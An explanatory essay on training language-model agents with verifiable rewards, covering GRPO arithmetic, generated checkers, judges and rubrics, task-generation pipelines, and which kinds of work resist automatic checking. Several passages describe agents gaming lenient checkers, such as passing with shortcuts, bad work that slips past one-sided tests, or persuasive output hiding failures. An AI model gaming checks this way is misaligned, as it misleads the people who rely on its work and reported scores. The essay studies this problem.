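# Which valuable tasks resist automatic checking, even with generated checkers

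## How does a checker turn a task into a reward?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models using scores from a computer program. The model attempts a task, the program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The method suits mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the known one, and programming, where a program can run tests. Developers now also use it to train agents, which are language models that operate browsers, file systems and other software over many steps to complete a task. But the method requires a program that can score the work, and a great deal of valuable work has no obvious program to score it.

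This training comes late, after pretraining on a very large body of text has taught a model to continue text and fine-tuning on worked examples has taught it to answer requests in the right form. Imitation is weaker at teaching judgment. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book on training small models, describes a search agent trained on thousands of expert traces, hundreds of which showed a person searching a second time. On a real question, the agent searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Scoring the agent's own attempts gives a training signal for the decision to search again, which copying the traces had not given.

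A **checker** is a program that inspects an agent's output, or the final state of the software the agent worked in, and returns a score, usually pass or fail. A **verifiable reward** is a training reward that comes from a checker or from comparison with a known answer.

### One task, from instruction to score

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a language model build working copies of real websites for agents to practise on. To copy apartments.com, the model worked from screenshots to produce the pages, a database of listings, and a small programming library that other programs can use to query the database. Such a copy is a synthetic environment, meaning generated software in which an agent can act and whose contents a checker can read.

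A language model then wrote tasks for the site. One task tells the agent to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price, from lowest to highest, and report the name and minimum monthly rent of the first. The model also wrote a short validation program that queries the database directly for the cheapest Columbus listing and returns its name and rent. Running the program confirms that the site has the data to answer the question. It also provides the expected answer for checking the agent's reply, whose text must include "Reed-Hill Apartments".

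The agent gets the instruction and a browser, but no direct access to the library or the database. It clicks and types in the browser to work out a reply, and the full record of those steps is its trajectory. The attempt scores 1 if the reply contains the expected text and 0 otherwise.

A program applies this test the same way every time, but the expected answer can still be wrong. Elsewhere in the same paper, Chae and colleagues list the same Columbus task with a different answer, "The Charles at Bexley" at 2938 a month. The likely cause is the fault they found most often in their checkers. Resetting the database fills the site with new random data, so the cheapest apartment changes but the stored answer does not. An agent that then reads the page correctly scores 0, which is a false fail. Four graduate students rated a small sample of the checkers and judged 76% of them correct. Rerunning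 the validation program after a reset catches this particular fault, so the figure is less alarming than it looks, but it does show that a score can be "verifiable" because of how it is produced and still be wrong.

### Eight attempts

Chae and colleagues used their scores to filter the agent's attempts. They fine-tuned the agent on only those that passed and left reinforcement learning for later work. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts. *UI-Mate* (2026) applies it to agents that operate graphical interfaces. The trainers run the same task in several separate copies of the environment, a checker scores the final state of each as 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another.

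The comparison is simple arithmetic. In the common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a group usually holds 8 or 16 attempts, according to Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Suppose the agent tries the apartment task eight times and two replies pass. The rewards add up to 2, so the group average is 2/8 = 0.25. Each attempt's *advantage* is its own reward minus that average: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for each pass, and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for each failure. The algorithm raises the probability of what the agent did in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one, in proportion. The same task gives different numbers as the agent improves:

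| Passes out of 8 | Group average | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When two of eight attempts pass, the standard deviation is 0.433, so advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 become about +1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop the division because it gives extra weight to questions where nearly all attempts get the same reward. This choice doesn't affect anything below, since the division rescales every pass in a group by the same factor.

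An advantage applies to the whole attempt, so every token (a word or fragment of a word) receives the same +0.75, including the tokens that opened the wrong menu. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes typical attempts as running 50 to 200 steps with a single reward at the end, so one bit of information has to cover every step. Training still works because useful steps appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, and this difference accumulates over many attempts.

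In the top and bottom rows of the table, all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. *UI-Mate* discards such groups. If all eight attempts fail, the task is still too hard to learn from. Training on a task also stops when all eight pass, however good or poor the replies are in respects the checker does not test.

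### Two passes, one reward

In the group with two passes, one passing reply might give the name and the rent in a single sentence, while the other gives them in the middle of five paragraphs about other apartments, after the agent has opened forty pages it didn't need. Anyone looking for an apartment would prefer the first, but both contain the required text, so both score 1 and get the same +0.75.

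*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) states formally that, with a pass/fail reward, every model that always passes achieves the maximum, whichever passing outputs it produces and however it spreads its probability among them. Plain reward maximisation has "no mechanism to prefer one over the other". Many training recipes break the tie with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model (the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the drift), which favours whatever the starting model already tended to do. In Dymetman's toy example, three of five possible outputs pass, and the starting model gives those three probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The passing distribution closest to the starting model keeps their proportions, giving them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so the rarest of the three stays the rarest even if it is the best. Dymetman argues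 that real models, which cannot match this distribution exactly, tend instead to concentrate on a few passing outputs. Some recipes, including that of Liu and colleagues, leave the penalty out.

Other details of an algorithm can also make it treat two passing answers differently. Liu and colleagues point out that the original GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a short correct answer is reinforced more per token than a long one. That would happen to favour the better apartment reply, but it would also favour a terse proof over a longer, clearer one.

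Training runs over thousands of tasks, so a habit that makes passing more likely gains reward on average even if no checker tests for it. An agent that sorts the list of apartments will name the cheapest one more often than an agent that guesses from the first page, so a pass/fail reward favours sorting. It doesn't favour qualities that leave the pass rate unchanged, such as whether the reply is readable or mentions that the advertised rent is for a studio with a two-year lease. Some of these qualities are trivial, but in other kinds of work they are most of what the customer is paying for.

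*SEVA* (2026) shows the same tie in fact-checking, where a model must label a claim and justify the label. Under a pass/fail reward, a correct label earns 1.0 whether the reasoning is good or poor. *SEVA* replaces that with a graded reward that also scores the reasoning, so a correct label earns about 1.13 with good reasoning and about 0.28 with poor reasoning. This requires a person or an automated checker to tell good reasoning from poor.

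### Judges and rubrics

The usual candidate is a **language-model judge**, a language model that reads an output or a trajectory and scores it. It often works from a **rubric**, a written list of criteria that it applies one by one. A rubric for the apartment task might require the reply to lead with the name and rent and leave out listings nobody asked about. Such criteria are easy to write in English but awkward to write as a program. How far to trust the resulting scores is a large, separate question.

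*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge with a checker for agents that repair software. The project's tests still decide whether an attempt passes. The model being trained then acts as the judge, comparing pairs of its own attempts at the same bug that either both passed or both failed. The rubric for failed attempts includes whether the agent searched the right part of the code and made plausible edits, while the rubric for passing attempts covers efficiency, how targeted the fix was, and whether the agent verified it. The comparisons become a small bonus or deduction, capped so that every passing attempt gets a higher reward than every failing one. In the main experiments the cap was 0.15 and applied only to failures. After the longer of two training runs, the 14-billion-parameter model went from 32.1% to 34.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark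 of real software issues. Repeat evaluations varied by about one point.

The judge helped mostly by providing a signal for groups in which every attempt failed, which would otherwise have produced none. Also ranking the passing attempts, so that good passes no longer tied with mediocre ones, did no better than leaving them unranked. This is only weak evidence against ranking them, because the benchmark counts only passes and would show no gain for a model that learned to write cleaner fixes at the same pass rate.

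*WebVibe* (2026), which trains models to generate websites, gives the judge a bigger share of the reward. A page that fails to load scores 0. Otherwise, half the reward is the fraction of automated navigation and widget checks the page passes, and the other half is a model judge's score for how closely the page resembles a set of reference images. A page that passes every check but scores 0.5 for resemblance earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, whereas a checker of function alone would give it 1. The judge still scores only resemblance, which is easier than judging whether a page looks good.

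*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives similar advantages to a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, even though the first group varies much more in quality. This step is fairly harmless with pass/fail rewards, but with a judge's graded scores it can make a difference of a few hundredths, which may be noise, affect training as strongly as a large difference would.

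Laboratories still prefer checkers when they can use them, because a program scores an attempt almost instantly, at almost no cost, and without running a second model. It also gives the same attempt the same score every time, and Verma argues that this lets developers work out what they are training the model to do.

Neither a checker nor a judge measures value directly. The score that training uses is a **proxy reward**, a stand-in for whatever the designers want, whichever of the two produces it. Verma says that a program can still be the wrong program even though it cannot be flattered. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's exact-match accuracy, the share of answers identical to the correct one, fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

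### Missing tasks and missing qualities

Most people moving to Columbus want to know which apartment to take, given things like a commute, a dog and a landlord they have never met, and not only which listing is cheapest. No database query returns that answer, so no validation program can store it. Chae and colleagues deliberately build tasks with a single well-defined answer, with good reason, because ambiguous tasks produce unreliable scores. As a result, the renter's question never enters the training set.

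The five-paragraph reply is a different problem, because the task is in the training set and has a working checker, but the checker doesn't measure one quality of the result. Both problems belong to the *coverage gap*, meaning the valuable tasks, and the qualities within a task, that no available checker measures. An agent gets no reward for a missing task, so any skill at it has to come from pretraining, human examples, or practice on other tasks that happens to carry over. When the checker misses only a quality, the agent is still rewarded for passing, and that quality can get worse if giving it up makes passing easier.

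The two problems also differ in how easy they are to notice. A developer can read through a list of training tasks and see that advice on where to live is missing. Bad replies that pass a checker are harder to spot, because the pass rate goes up whether or not the replies are good. But a quality the checker misses is easier to fix than a missing checker. The checker already determines whether the answer is correct, so a judge only has to assess the rest, as in *WebVibe*. For a task with no checker, the judge's verdict would have to be the entire reward.

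## How are checkers generated, and which tasks drop out?

For the apartment task, a language model wrote the website, the instruction and the checker. Doing this by hand is slow, because someone has to invent a plausible goal, fill a spreadsheet or an inbox with coherent data, and write inspection code that often serves only one task. Generating tasks takes less work, but the tasks are often faulty, so the pipelines that produce them also include several filters. Some tasks drop out because a file is missing or a checker crashes, and others because no program can score them. The second group belongs to the coverage gap.

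Four pipelines from 2026 show most of the variety. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for 33 desktop applications, including browsers, spreadsheets and the 3D program Blender. *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) builds working imitations of 34 consumer phone apps. *ClawGym* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer and works with the files there. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also generates office-style work, but adds a simulated user who can change the request or the files during a task.

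### Proposing the task

In PhoneWorld, each app exists before its tasks. It has fixed content, such as films or chat groups, and a small database that records what the user changes, such as favourites, messages and orders. A generator then writes each instruction together with its checker. In one task, the agent must search for "Project Group" in a copy of the messaging app QQ and tap Favorite. The checker checks the favourites table for an entry of type "group" with the number 4. The app's content determines which questions have answers, its page designs determine what an agent can do, and its database determines which results a program can confirm. This design keeps the generator from proposing uncheckable tasks, so nobody has to remove them later.

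Wei and colleagues work in the opposite order, to avoid filling their benchmark with tasks that are already easy to check. Their model proposes goals that a user of the software might plausibly have, without working from the list of available checks. A filter removes goals that are trivial, too short or too linear, and goals for which the model can't produce coherent input files. The pipeline then compares the remaining goals with the available checks. If a check already covers the result, the task stays. If the application stores the result but no check reads it yet, the model writes one.

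Starting from goals makes it possible to check tasks whose results leave evidence that code can read, even if nobody had written that code before. Goals that leave no such evidence still drop out. For example, someone might reasonably want a budget spreadsheet to be easier for a board to follow, but no cell would show whether it is.

Wei and colleagues also don't follow the goals-first order strictly. They periodically review the tasks for each application, look for features that the set neglects, and give priority to filling "gaps with reliable verification paths". This is sensible for anyone who needs a working benchmark, but it makes checkability a reason to propose one task rather than another, which the goals-first order was supposed to prevent.

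Neither paper tests whether the order changes what an agent learns. The closest evidence is an experiment in ClawGym, which generates tasks in two ways. The user-first method combines an invented user profile with one of 43 types of scenario and a few basic operations, such as searching the web or editing a document. The skill-first method combines one main skill with up to three others, where a skill is a packaged set of instructions for doing a particular job in OpenClaw. Bai and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model separately on user-first tasks, skill-first tasks and a mixture of both. It scored 53.65, 52.27 and 56.82 respectively on their own benchmark, and 84.92, 80.05 and 86.00 on PinchBench, an outside benchmark.

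The user-first tasks were somewhat better, and the mixture was better still. But this is weak evidence about the coverage gap, because a difference of about one point on the first benchmark is close to the variation between repeated runs, and even the user-first route specifies which operations the generator should include.

### Building the world

Tasks can also drop out before anyone proposes them, because the software they need was never built. Liu and colleagues start from screenshots and recorded sessions from the real phone apps. They count how often each type of page appears, build the common pages first, and add only some of the rarer ones.

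They then compared the copies of four apps with 6,442 recorded page visits. Pages that exist in the copies in some form account for 97.7% of the visits, and pages that an agent can reach and use account for 92.4%. Pages whose main function works, so that tapping the button produces the expected change, account for 73.0% overall and 51.0% in the weakest app. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a task-oriented reconstruction that leaves out deeper functions, which depend on the company's own services. A checker that reads the database can't verify an action that doesn't change it, so the main function can't become a task on pages that account for over a quarter of the recorded visits to these four apps.

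ClawGym drops material at a similar point, before it writes any skill-based tasks. A language model labels each skill in a public registry as suitable or unsuitable. Unsuitable skills include those with too little detail and those that need login credentials the pipeline doesn't have. For example, updating a company's sales system is valuable work, but an agent can't practise it without access to the system or a convincing copy.

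GPT-5 invents the files that the remaining tasks need. It gives spreadsheets and other structured files explicit columns and values so that a checker can later recompute the totals. Inventing the files avoids exposing anyone's private data, but it also means that the files an agent practises on are shaped partly by what is easy to check. Zou and colleagues partly avoid this by starting some tasks from existing material, including company filings, code repositories and the Enron email archive. They keep such a task only if the material contributes to the work.

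### Writing the checker

Desktop applications differ in what a program can read from them. Wei and colleagues have a coding agent list what each application exposes, such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or the saved file. The agent then writes an average of 17.7 small commands per application, which return facts about the application's state. A finished task combines an average of 6.9 checks, and the score is the fraction that pass.

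One of the paper's tasks, for the music notation program MuseScore, asks the agent to arrange a four-bar piano piece for piano quartet. The instruction already specifies what the other instruments should play, which is normally the hard part of arranging, so an agent can complete the task without arranging anything itself. The instruction gives the viola one whole note per bar, with the pitches A3, D4, G3 and C4, lists every note of the cello part, and assigns a dynamic marking to each bar. The checks printed in the paper confirm that the score has four parts, at least 52 notes, the right dynamics and exactly four staccato marks. They count notes without comparing pitches, although the paper prints only a representative selection of the checks.

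This makes it hard to tell from task titles what a pipeline has left out. The set includes arranging music and writing a vault of recipes, and the printed checks for the recipe vault look for folders, tags and links between notes. Someone would have to read the instructions and checks together to notice that musical judgment and good cooking are missing.

Most of these checkers also check only the final state. The QQ checker requires the right group to be among the favourites, so an agent that marked every group as a favourite would also pass. Bai and colleagues concede that a complete evaluation would consider whether an agent's actions were safe and efficient and how it recovered from errors. They leave this to future work because agents can reach the same correct result through different valid steps, which makes the steps hard to score consistently.

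Cowork-Gym checks some of the agent's steps when the task depends on them. For example, if the simulated user replaces a source table, the checker can look for evidence that the agent read the new version before recalculating. One model builds the task and another writes the checker. The second model has to treat the first's reference answer as a hypothesis and reproduce the key results from the input files, so an error in the reference answer is less likely to become an error in the reward.

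### Testing the checker

A checker is a generated program, and it can pass bad work or fail good work. The easiest way to test for false passes is to run the checker before an agent has done anything. Bai and colleagues do this by scoring the starting files with no output added.

Bai and colleagues discard a checker if it gives more than a trivial score to a workspace the agent hasn't touched. Suppose a task is to merge three sales files into one report. A careless checker might award a point for each source file that is still there, a point if the report exists, and a point if its totals are correct. An agent that did nothing would then score 3 out of 5, or 0.6.

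Many bad checkers pass this test. A checker that accepts an empty file with the right name still gives the untouched folder zero, because the file isn't there yet. To catch such leniency, Bai and colleagues have GPT-5.4 read the checker alongside the instruction and judge whether the checker covers the core requirements. The same review looks for checkers that are too strict, such as those that demand exact wording the instruction doesn't specify.

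Zou and colleagues run the checker on more cases. It must pass a correct completion and fail the untouched state, missing files, malformed files, files that contradict one another, and outputs with a wrong value in an important place. The tests also include shortcuts specific to the task, such as presenting an existing file as finished work. If a checker rejects the correct completion, its author must find the fault and may not just weaken the core checks until the completion passes. The pipeline sends faulty environments back for repair and rejects those that still fail after the allowed number of attempts.

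These cases cover many more mistakes than the untouched workspace does, but a model still has to generate them in advance. A single correct completion is an especially narrow test of whether a checker is too strict, because an agent may find a very different valid solution.

Wei and colleagues therefore test their checkers on real agent runs. They generated 450 fairly simple tasks, had a strong agent attempt each one, and saved the final state. A language-model judge then scored every criterion independently of the checker. Their scores differed on at least one criterion in 159 tasks, and the pipeline attributed 76 of these cases to errors in the checker. It repaired 68 of the 76 within three rounds.

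In one case, an agent imported three photographs into the program darktable, tagged them and gave them star ratings, as instructed. The checker wrongly failed the agent on four of ten criteria because it looked for the tags in `library.db`, while the current version of darktable keeps them in `data.db`. Written tests easily miss this kind of false fail, since whoever writes them may share the checker author's mistaken belief about where the tags are.

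The repairs raised agreement with human verdicts from 85.2% to 94.1% on a set of 120 tasks. This means that about one in six of the simple tasks had a faulty checker even after the underlying commands had passed their own tests. The method repairs a checker only when the judge disagrees with it, so it misses cases where both accept the same bad result.

All of these tests compare a checker with the instruction. They can show that a checker fails to test something the instruction requires, but if the instruction doesn't require a readable report, a checker that doesn't test readability passes all of them.

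### Trying the task with live agents

For their benchmark of 200 tasks, Bai and colleagues also filter candidate tasks by how well agents perform on them. A strong agent and a smaller one each try a task four times. The task stays only if the strong agent's average score is at least 0.2, the smaller agent's is no more than 0.6, and the strong agent does better than the smaller one. These rules remove tasks that are too easy to distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones, and tasks on which even the strong agent makes little progress.

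If a strong agent averages 0.1 on a task, the checker may be broken, an input file may be missing, or the work may be very hard. The score alone doesn't show which, so the hardest legitimate tasks drop out along with the defective ones. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a reliable benchmark, but it makes the upper limit of difficulty depend on which strong agent the designers used. People then review the remaining candidates with help from GPT-5.4. The designers also confirm that a full score is possible on each task, using either a successful run or a completion that a person constructed.

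Zou and colleagues instead use live attempts to select examples for fine-tuning. They remove attempts that have incomplete or corrupted records, fail the verifier, or include a claim of success that the files don't support. An agent may make mistakes during an attempt as long as it recovers. An environment can remain even if every attempt in it fails, but then it adds nothing to the fine-tuning data.

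### Handing over to a judge

The four pipelines differ widely in how they handle criteria that code can't settle. PhoneWorld has no judge in its reward. Its audited benchmark has 120 tasks, and the checkers test the agent's answer in 49 of them and query the database in the other 71.

Wei and colleagues mark the criteria that need a visual judgment and exclude any task with such a criterion from the benchmark. In the diagram program Draw.io, for instance, a checker can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes as intended. The excluded tasks remain available for research on judges.

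Some evidence supports this caution. On the 120 tasks with human verdicts, the checkers agreed with people on 113 and a language-model judge agreed on 95. The judge worked from screenshots and often missed small errors, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. But the comparison favored the checkers because tasks with visual criteria had already been removed, so it provides little evidence of how a judge would do on the arrow.

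ClawGym keeps such criteria and gives them to a judge. GPT-5 writes a rubric for qualities such as tone, clarity and organisation, and a reviewing model looks for items that repeat the code checks. When a task has both code checks and a rubric, the code checks count for 70% of the score and the rubric for 30%.

The rubric has less influence than its weight of 0.3 suggests. Only 44 of the 200 benchmark tasks have one, and the other 156 are checked entirely by code. The judge's scores therefore account for at most 44 × 0.3 = 13.2 of the 200 points, or 6.6%. When Bai and colleagues select attempts for fine-tuning, a cut-off score of 0.5 works best, so an attempt that passes every code check is included however badly it is written. For reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, they drop the judge and use only the code checker, so tone and clarity don't affect the reward, though they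 are part of the task design.

Cowork-Gym makes a low judge score count for more by multiplying the two scores, each raised to a power that reflects its weight, instead of adding them. With ClawGym's weights, an attempt that gets 1 from the code and 0.2 from the judge would receive 0.76 by addition and about 0.62 by multiplication. If the judge gave it 0, the total would be 0.7 by addition but 0 by multiplication. Multiplying makes it harder to score well while neglecting the qualities that only a judge can score, but it also means that one mistaken zero from the judge gives correct work a total of zero.

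### How many tasks survive?

The papers report some filters in detail and others not at all.

| Pipeline and filter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: skills suitable for tasks | about 30,000 | about 16,000 |
| Bai and colleagues: generated tasks | not reported | 13,500 |
| Bai and colleagues: candidates for the benchmark | not reported | 200 |
| Wei and colleagues: proposed goals | not reported | not reported |
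| Wei and colleagues: tasks that code can fully check | 1,017 | 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues: generated tasks | not reported | 7,936 |
| Zou and colleagues: generated environments | not reported | 64,888 |
| Zou and colleagues: attempts with valid records and outcomes | 77,729 | 24,732 |
| Zou and colleagues: valid attempts chosen for fine-tuning | 24,732 | 17,312 |

The 1,017 is the sum of the 1,000 tasks in the benchmark and the 17 that Wei and colleagues excluded. The filter in the last row differs from the others because it picks the attempts from which a particular model seems likely to learn most, so the attempts it drops weren't necessarily bad.

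None of the four papers reports how many proposed tasks its pipeline rejected because nobody could write a checker for them. The closest figure is the 17 exclusions, which count only tasks that a model had proposed, that had passed the earlier filters, and whose goals the generator had turned into precise instructions. The figure leaves out goals dropped earlier and decisions such as what the viola should play, so it doesn't show that code can score more than 98% of desktop work.

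Zou and colleagues, whose set of surviving tasks is by far the largest, warn that its size doesn't make it representative. Their list of task types may omit whole kinds of work, along with cultures, languages and accessibility needs. The set is also weighted towards browser, file, data and office tasks, and away from specialised desktop software, complex visual interfaces, audio and video. They call for future work comparing the generated tasks with the tasks people really do. They also say larger human audits are needed to measure how often their checkers accept bad work or reject good work, particularly for open-ended results.

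## What makes a task resist a checker, and how much work is like that?

None of the four pipelines records how many tasks it lost because no program could score them, so estimates of how much work resists checking usually start from a list of what people do in their jobs. These estimates tend to rate every task on a single scale from easy to hard to verify, which doesn't show why a task is hard. The reason matters because better generated checkers can remove some obstacles but not others.

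### Five obstacles

Checking can take too much work. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, as the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He suggests doing part of the work in advance. An answer key lets anyone check a competition mathematics answer in a second, and a good set of test cases makes checking a program just as quick. Somebody has to write the key or the tests only once to check thousands of attempts. Language models make this preparation much easier. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of models writing many of the tests for a large software system. It also mentions Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones.

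Another of its examples is clicking on a web address that a model supplies, to see whether it is real. This takes little effort partly because it confirms only that the page exists, not that it supports the sentence citing it. A second model could compare the page with the sentence, so generated checkers could probably remove most of the work of fact-checking an essay, at least for claims with public sources. Preparation sometimes helps only partly. Wei notes that if the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous players is enough to check many answers, but someone still has to look up a player who isn't on it.

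Some tasks also resist a checker because their results take too long to arrive. Another of Wei's examples is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but years to test for benefits to a population. No checker can shorten that wait. A generated program could immediately confirm that the diet supplies enough vitamin C, or predict its effects from older studies, but the reward would then depend on that check or prediction rather than on people's health. The delay is a bigger problem in training because the algorithm needs scores for a great many attempts.

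Some tasks are hard to check because the facts needed to judge them are never recorded. A manager choosing which of two employees to promote may need to know who calmed an angry client over the phone, or who did the analysis that a colleague later presented. A better checker would still lack these facts unless more of the work were recorded, which companies have started to do. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites a report that Meta has begun capturing employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents. Such records might show who did the analysis, but finding out who calmed the client would require recording phone calls too.

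Experts may have all the facts and still disagree. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use the outcomes of psychotherapy as their example of contested professional judgment. One therapist may think that a client who has just left a marriage is much better, while another sees the same old pattern. This makes therapy a *fuzzy task*, one without clear criteria of success, on which reasonable experts may disagree. A language model can easily write a rubric for such a task, and the scores may be very consistent, but only because the rubric uses one side's criteria. That is reasonable if the client chose those criteria. For example, if she came to therapy to sleep through the night, her therapist can use a sleep log to check whether she does.

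People may also agree and be wrong. A *hard-to-supervise task* is one where people's judgment of the result is systematically flawed, as it may be in some research. Corporate strategy is a more familiar example. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that agents can learn to produce persuasive rhetoric and good quarterly figures while the real failure stays hidden for years. If directors are all misled by the same confident prose, their scores will match and look like a reliable standard, which makes the problem harder to notice than when two therapists disagree.

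A generated checker designed to match the directors' verdicts would copy their mistake, and an audit that counts agreement with people as success, like the one for OpenComputer, would approve the checker. Designers can avoid this when they know the truth independently, for instance because they planted an error in a financial model for the agent to find. But planted errors may be easier to find than accidental ones.

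Many tasks are hard to check for several reasons at once. Better fact-checking would make a start-up's pitch easier to assess, but the investor would still wait years for the result, and much of what matters about the founders isn't written down.

Sometimes a task looks uncheckable only because the attempts at it are so bad. The blog post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* compares attempts by 12 models, spanning three years, to reproduce one piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had nothing to grade. This obstacle goes away as models improve, even without better checkers.

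### Verifier's law

Jason Wei argues that developers' ability to train AI on a task depends on five properties:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- **Fast to verify:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable to verify:** it is possible to check many solutions at once.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
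- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

From these he derives *verifier's law*, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily the results can be verified. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

One of his examples is a geometry problem for AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, tests them and improves on the best. The problem asks for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Everyone agrees that smaller is better, and a program can measure many proposed arrangements quickly and exactly, then rank them by size. Pass/fail tasks don't allow this kind of ranking, but averaging the results over many examples gives a graded score.

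Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. The history of benchmarks is therefore good evidence that AI quickly solves tasks that are easy to check. It is much weaker evidence that AI stays bad at tasks that are hard to check, because researchers have rarely measured those.

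The law also depends heavily on low noise. Wei's definition of objective truth requires only that everyone agree, so directors who share a mistaken view of a strategy paper satisfy it. Their verdict can also be fast and graded. Only the low-noise property rules the task out, and developers can't measure noise without an independent way of knowing which papers are good.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the more general idea that checking work is easier than producing it. He traces this intuition to the question in computer science of whether P equals NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve. But that comparison covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

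Outside that class, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can determine whether every program stops.

But people who delegate work don't have to accept an arbitrary program. They can ask for one that will clearly finish running, and they can send back anything they can't follow. A fault that is hard to find is also usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. A reviewer may miss a security hole in 10,000 lines of code but can quickly confirm a report that a particular line exposes everyone's passwords.

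How well this reply works depends on the checker. It works almost perfectly for Lean, because a model gets no credit unless it supplies a proof that Lean can verify. Most generated checkers don't require a proof. They score whatever the agent hands in, and training pushes the agent towards whatever scores well, including work with faults that the checker misses. Wentworth thinks checking is most likely to be harder than producing when there is this kind of adversarial pressure. For example, a layperson can see whether photographs load on a site like Instagram, but not whether strangers can read private messages, although Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether such a site is working properly.

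Confirming a reported fault is also much easier than confirming that no faults remain. A reviewer can verify and fix twenty security holes and still not know whether there are more.

### What a pass is worth

Failing a *one-sided check* shows that work is bad, but passing it does not show that the work is good. Suppose an agent produces 100 pieces of work, of which 50 are good. All the good work passes, and so does 20% of the bad work, or 10 pieces. Of the 60 pieces that pass, 50 are good, so work that passes has an 83% chance of being good.

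Now suppose training rewards every pass, and the agent learns to produce bad work that passes the check 90% of the time. If half the work is still good, 50 good pieces and 45 bad ones pass out of 100, so work that passes has only a 53% chance of being good (50/95). The pass rate has risen from 60% to 95%, which looks like excellent progress to anyone watching the training score.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how one-sided some real checks are. They compared each check's verdicts with the true answers for two small language models, before any training on the checks. For programming problems, the check was the set of public example tests. For logic puzzles, it was whether the answer had the right format and respected some basic constraints. For mathematics, the model looked for errors in its own solutions. These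 are the results for the smaller model:

| Problem set | Check | Wrong answers rejected | Passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| TACO | public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic | constraints | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench | model looks for errors | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The public tests and the constraints never reject a correct answer, because they only check conditions that every correct answer must satisfy. The model looking for errors can reject correct answers, but about 96% of the solutions it rejected were wrong.

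The public tests for TACO reject nearly as many wrong programs as those for CodeContests, but a program that passes on TACO is much less likely to be correct, because a smaller share of the model's attempts are correct to begin with. Since every correct program passes, the figures imply that about 25% of attempts were correct on CodeContests and only about 6% on TACO. Out of 1,000 attempts on TACO, about 62 correct programs pass along with about 113 wrong ones. With checks of equal quality, a pass is least informative on the tasks the model gets wrong most, which are often the ones developers most want it to learn.

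When a wrong program passes the checker, GRPO gives it the same positive advantage as a correct one. Xu and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns only from failures. It makes failed attempts less likely and treats passing ones as unlabelled. The correction is weighted by the fraction of attempts in the group that passed. If two out of eight pass, the weight is 0.25, and if none pass, it is zero, because there is no sign that the model can produce anything better.

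They tested this on the five problem sets, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was truly correct. The smaller model solved an average of 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after training on failures alone. The larger one went from 44.9% to 48.3% and 52.1%. So rewarding passes on a one-sided check didn't make these models worse by this measure, unlike the invented agent above, whose work never improved, but it helped them less than training on failures alone. However, one correct answer in 16 is a lenient standard, and it doesn't measure how far a user could trust a single answer that passes the check.

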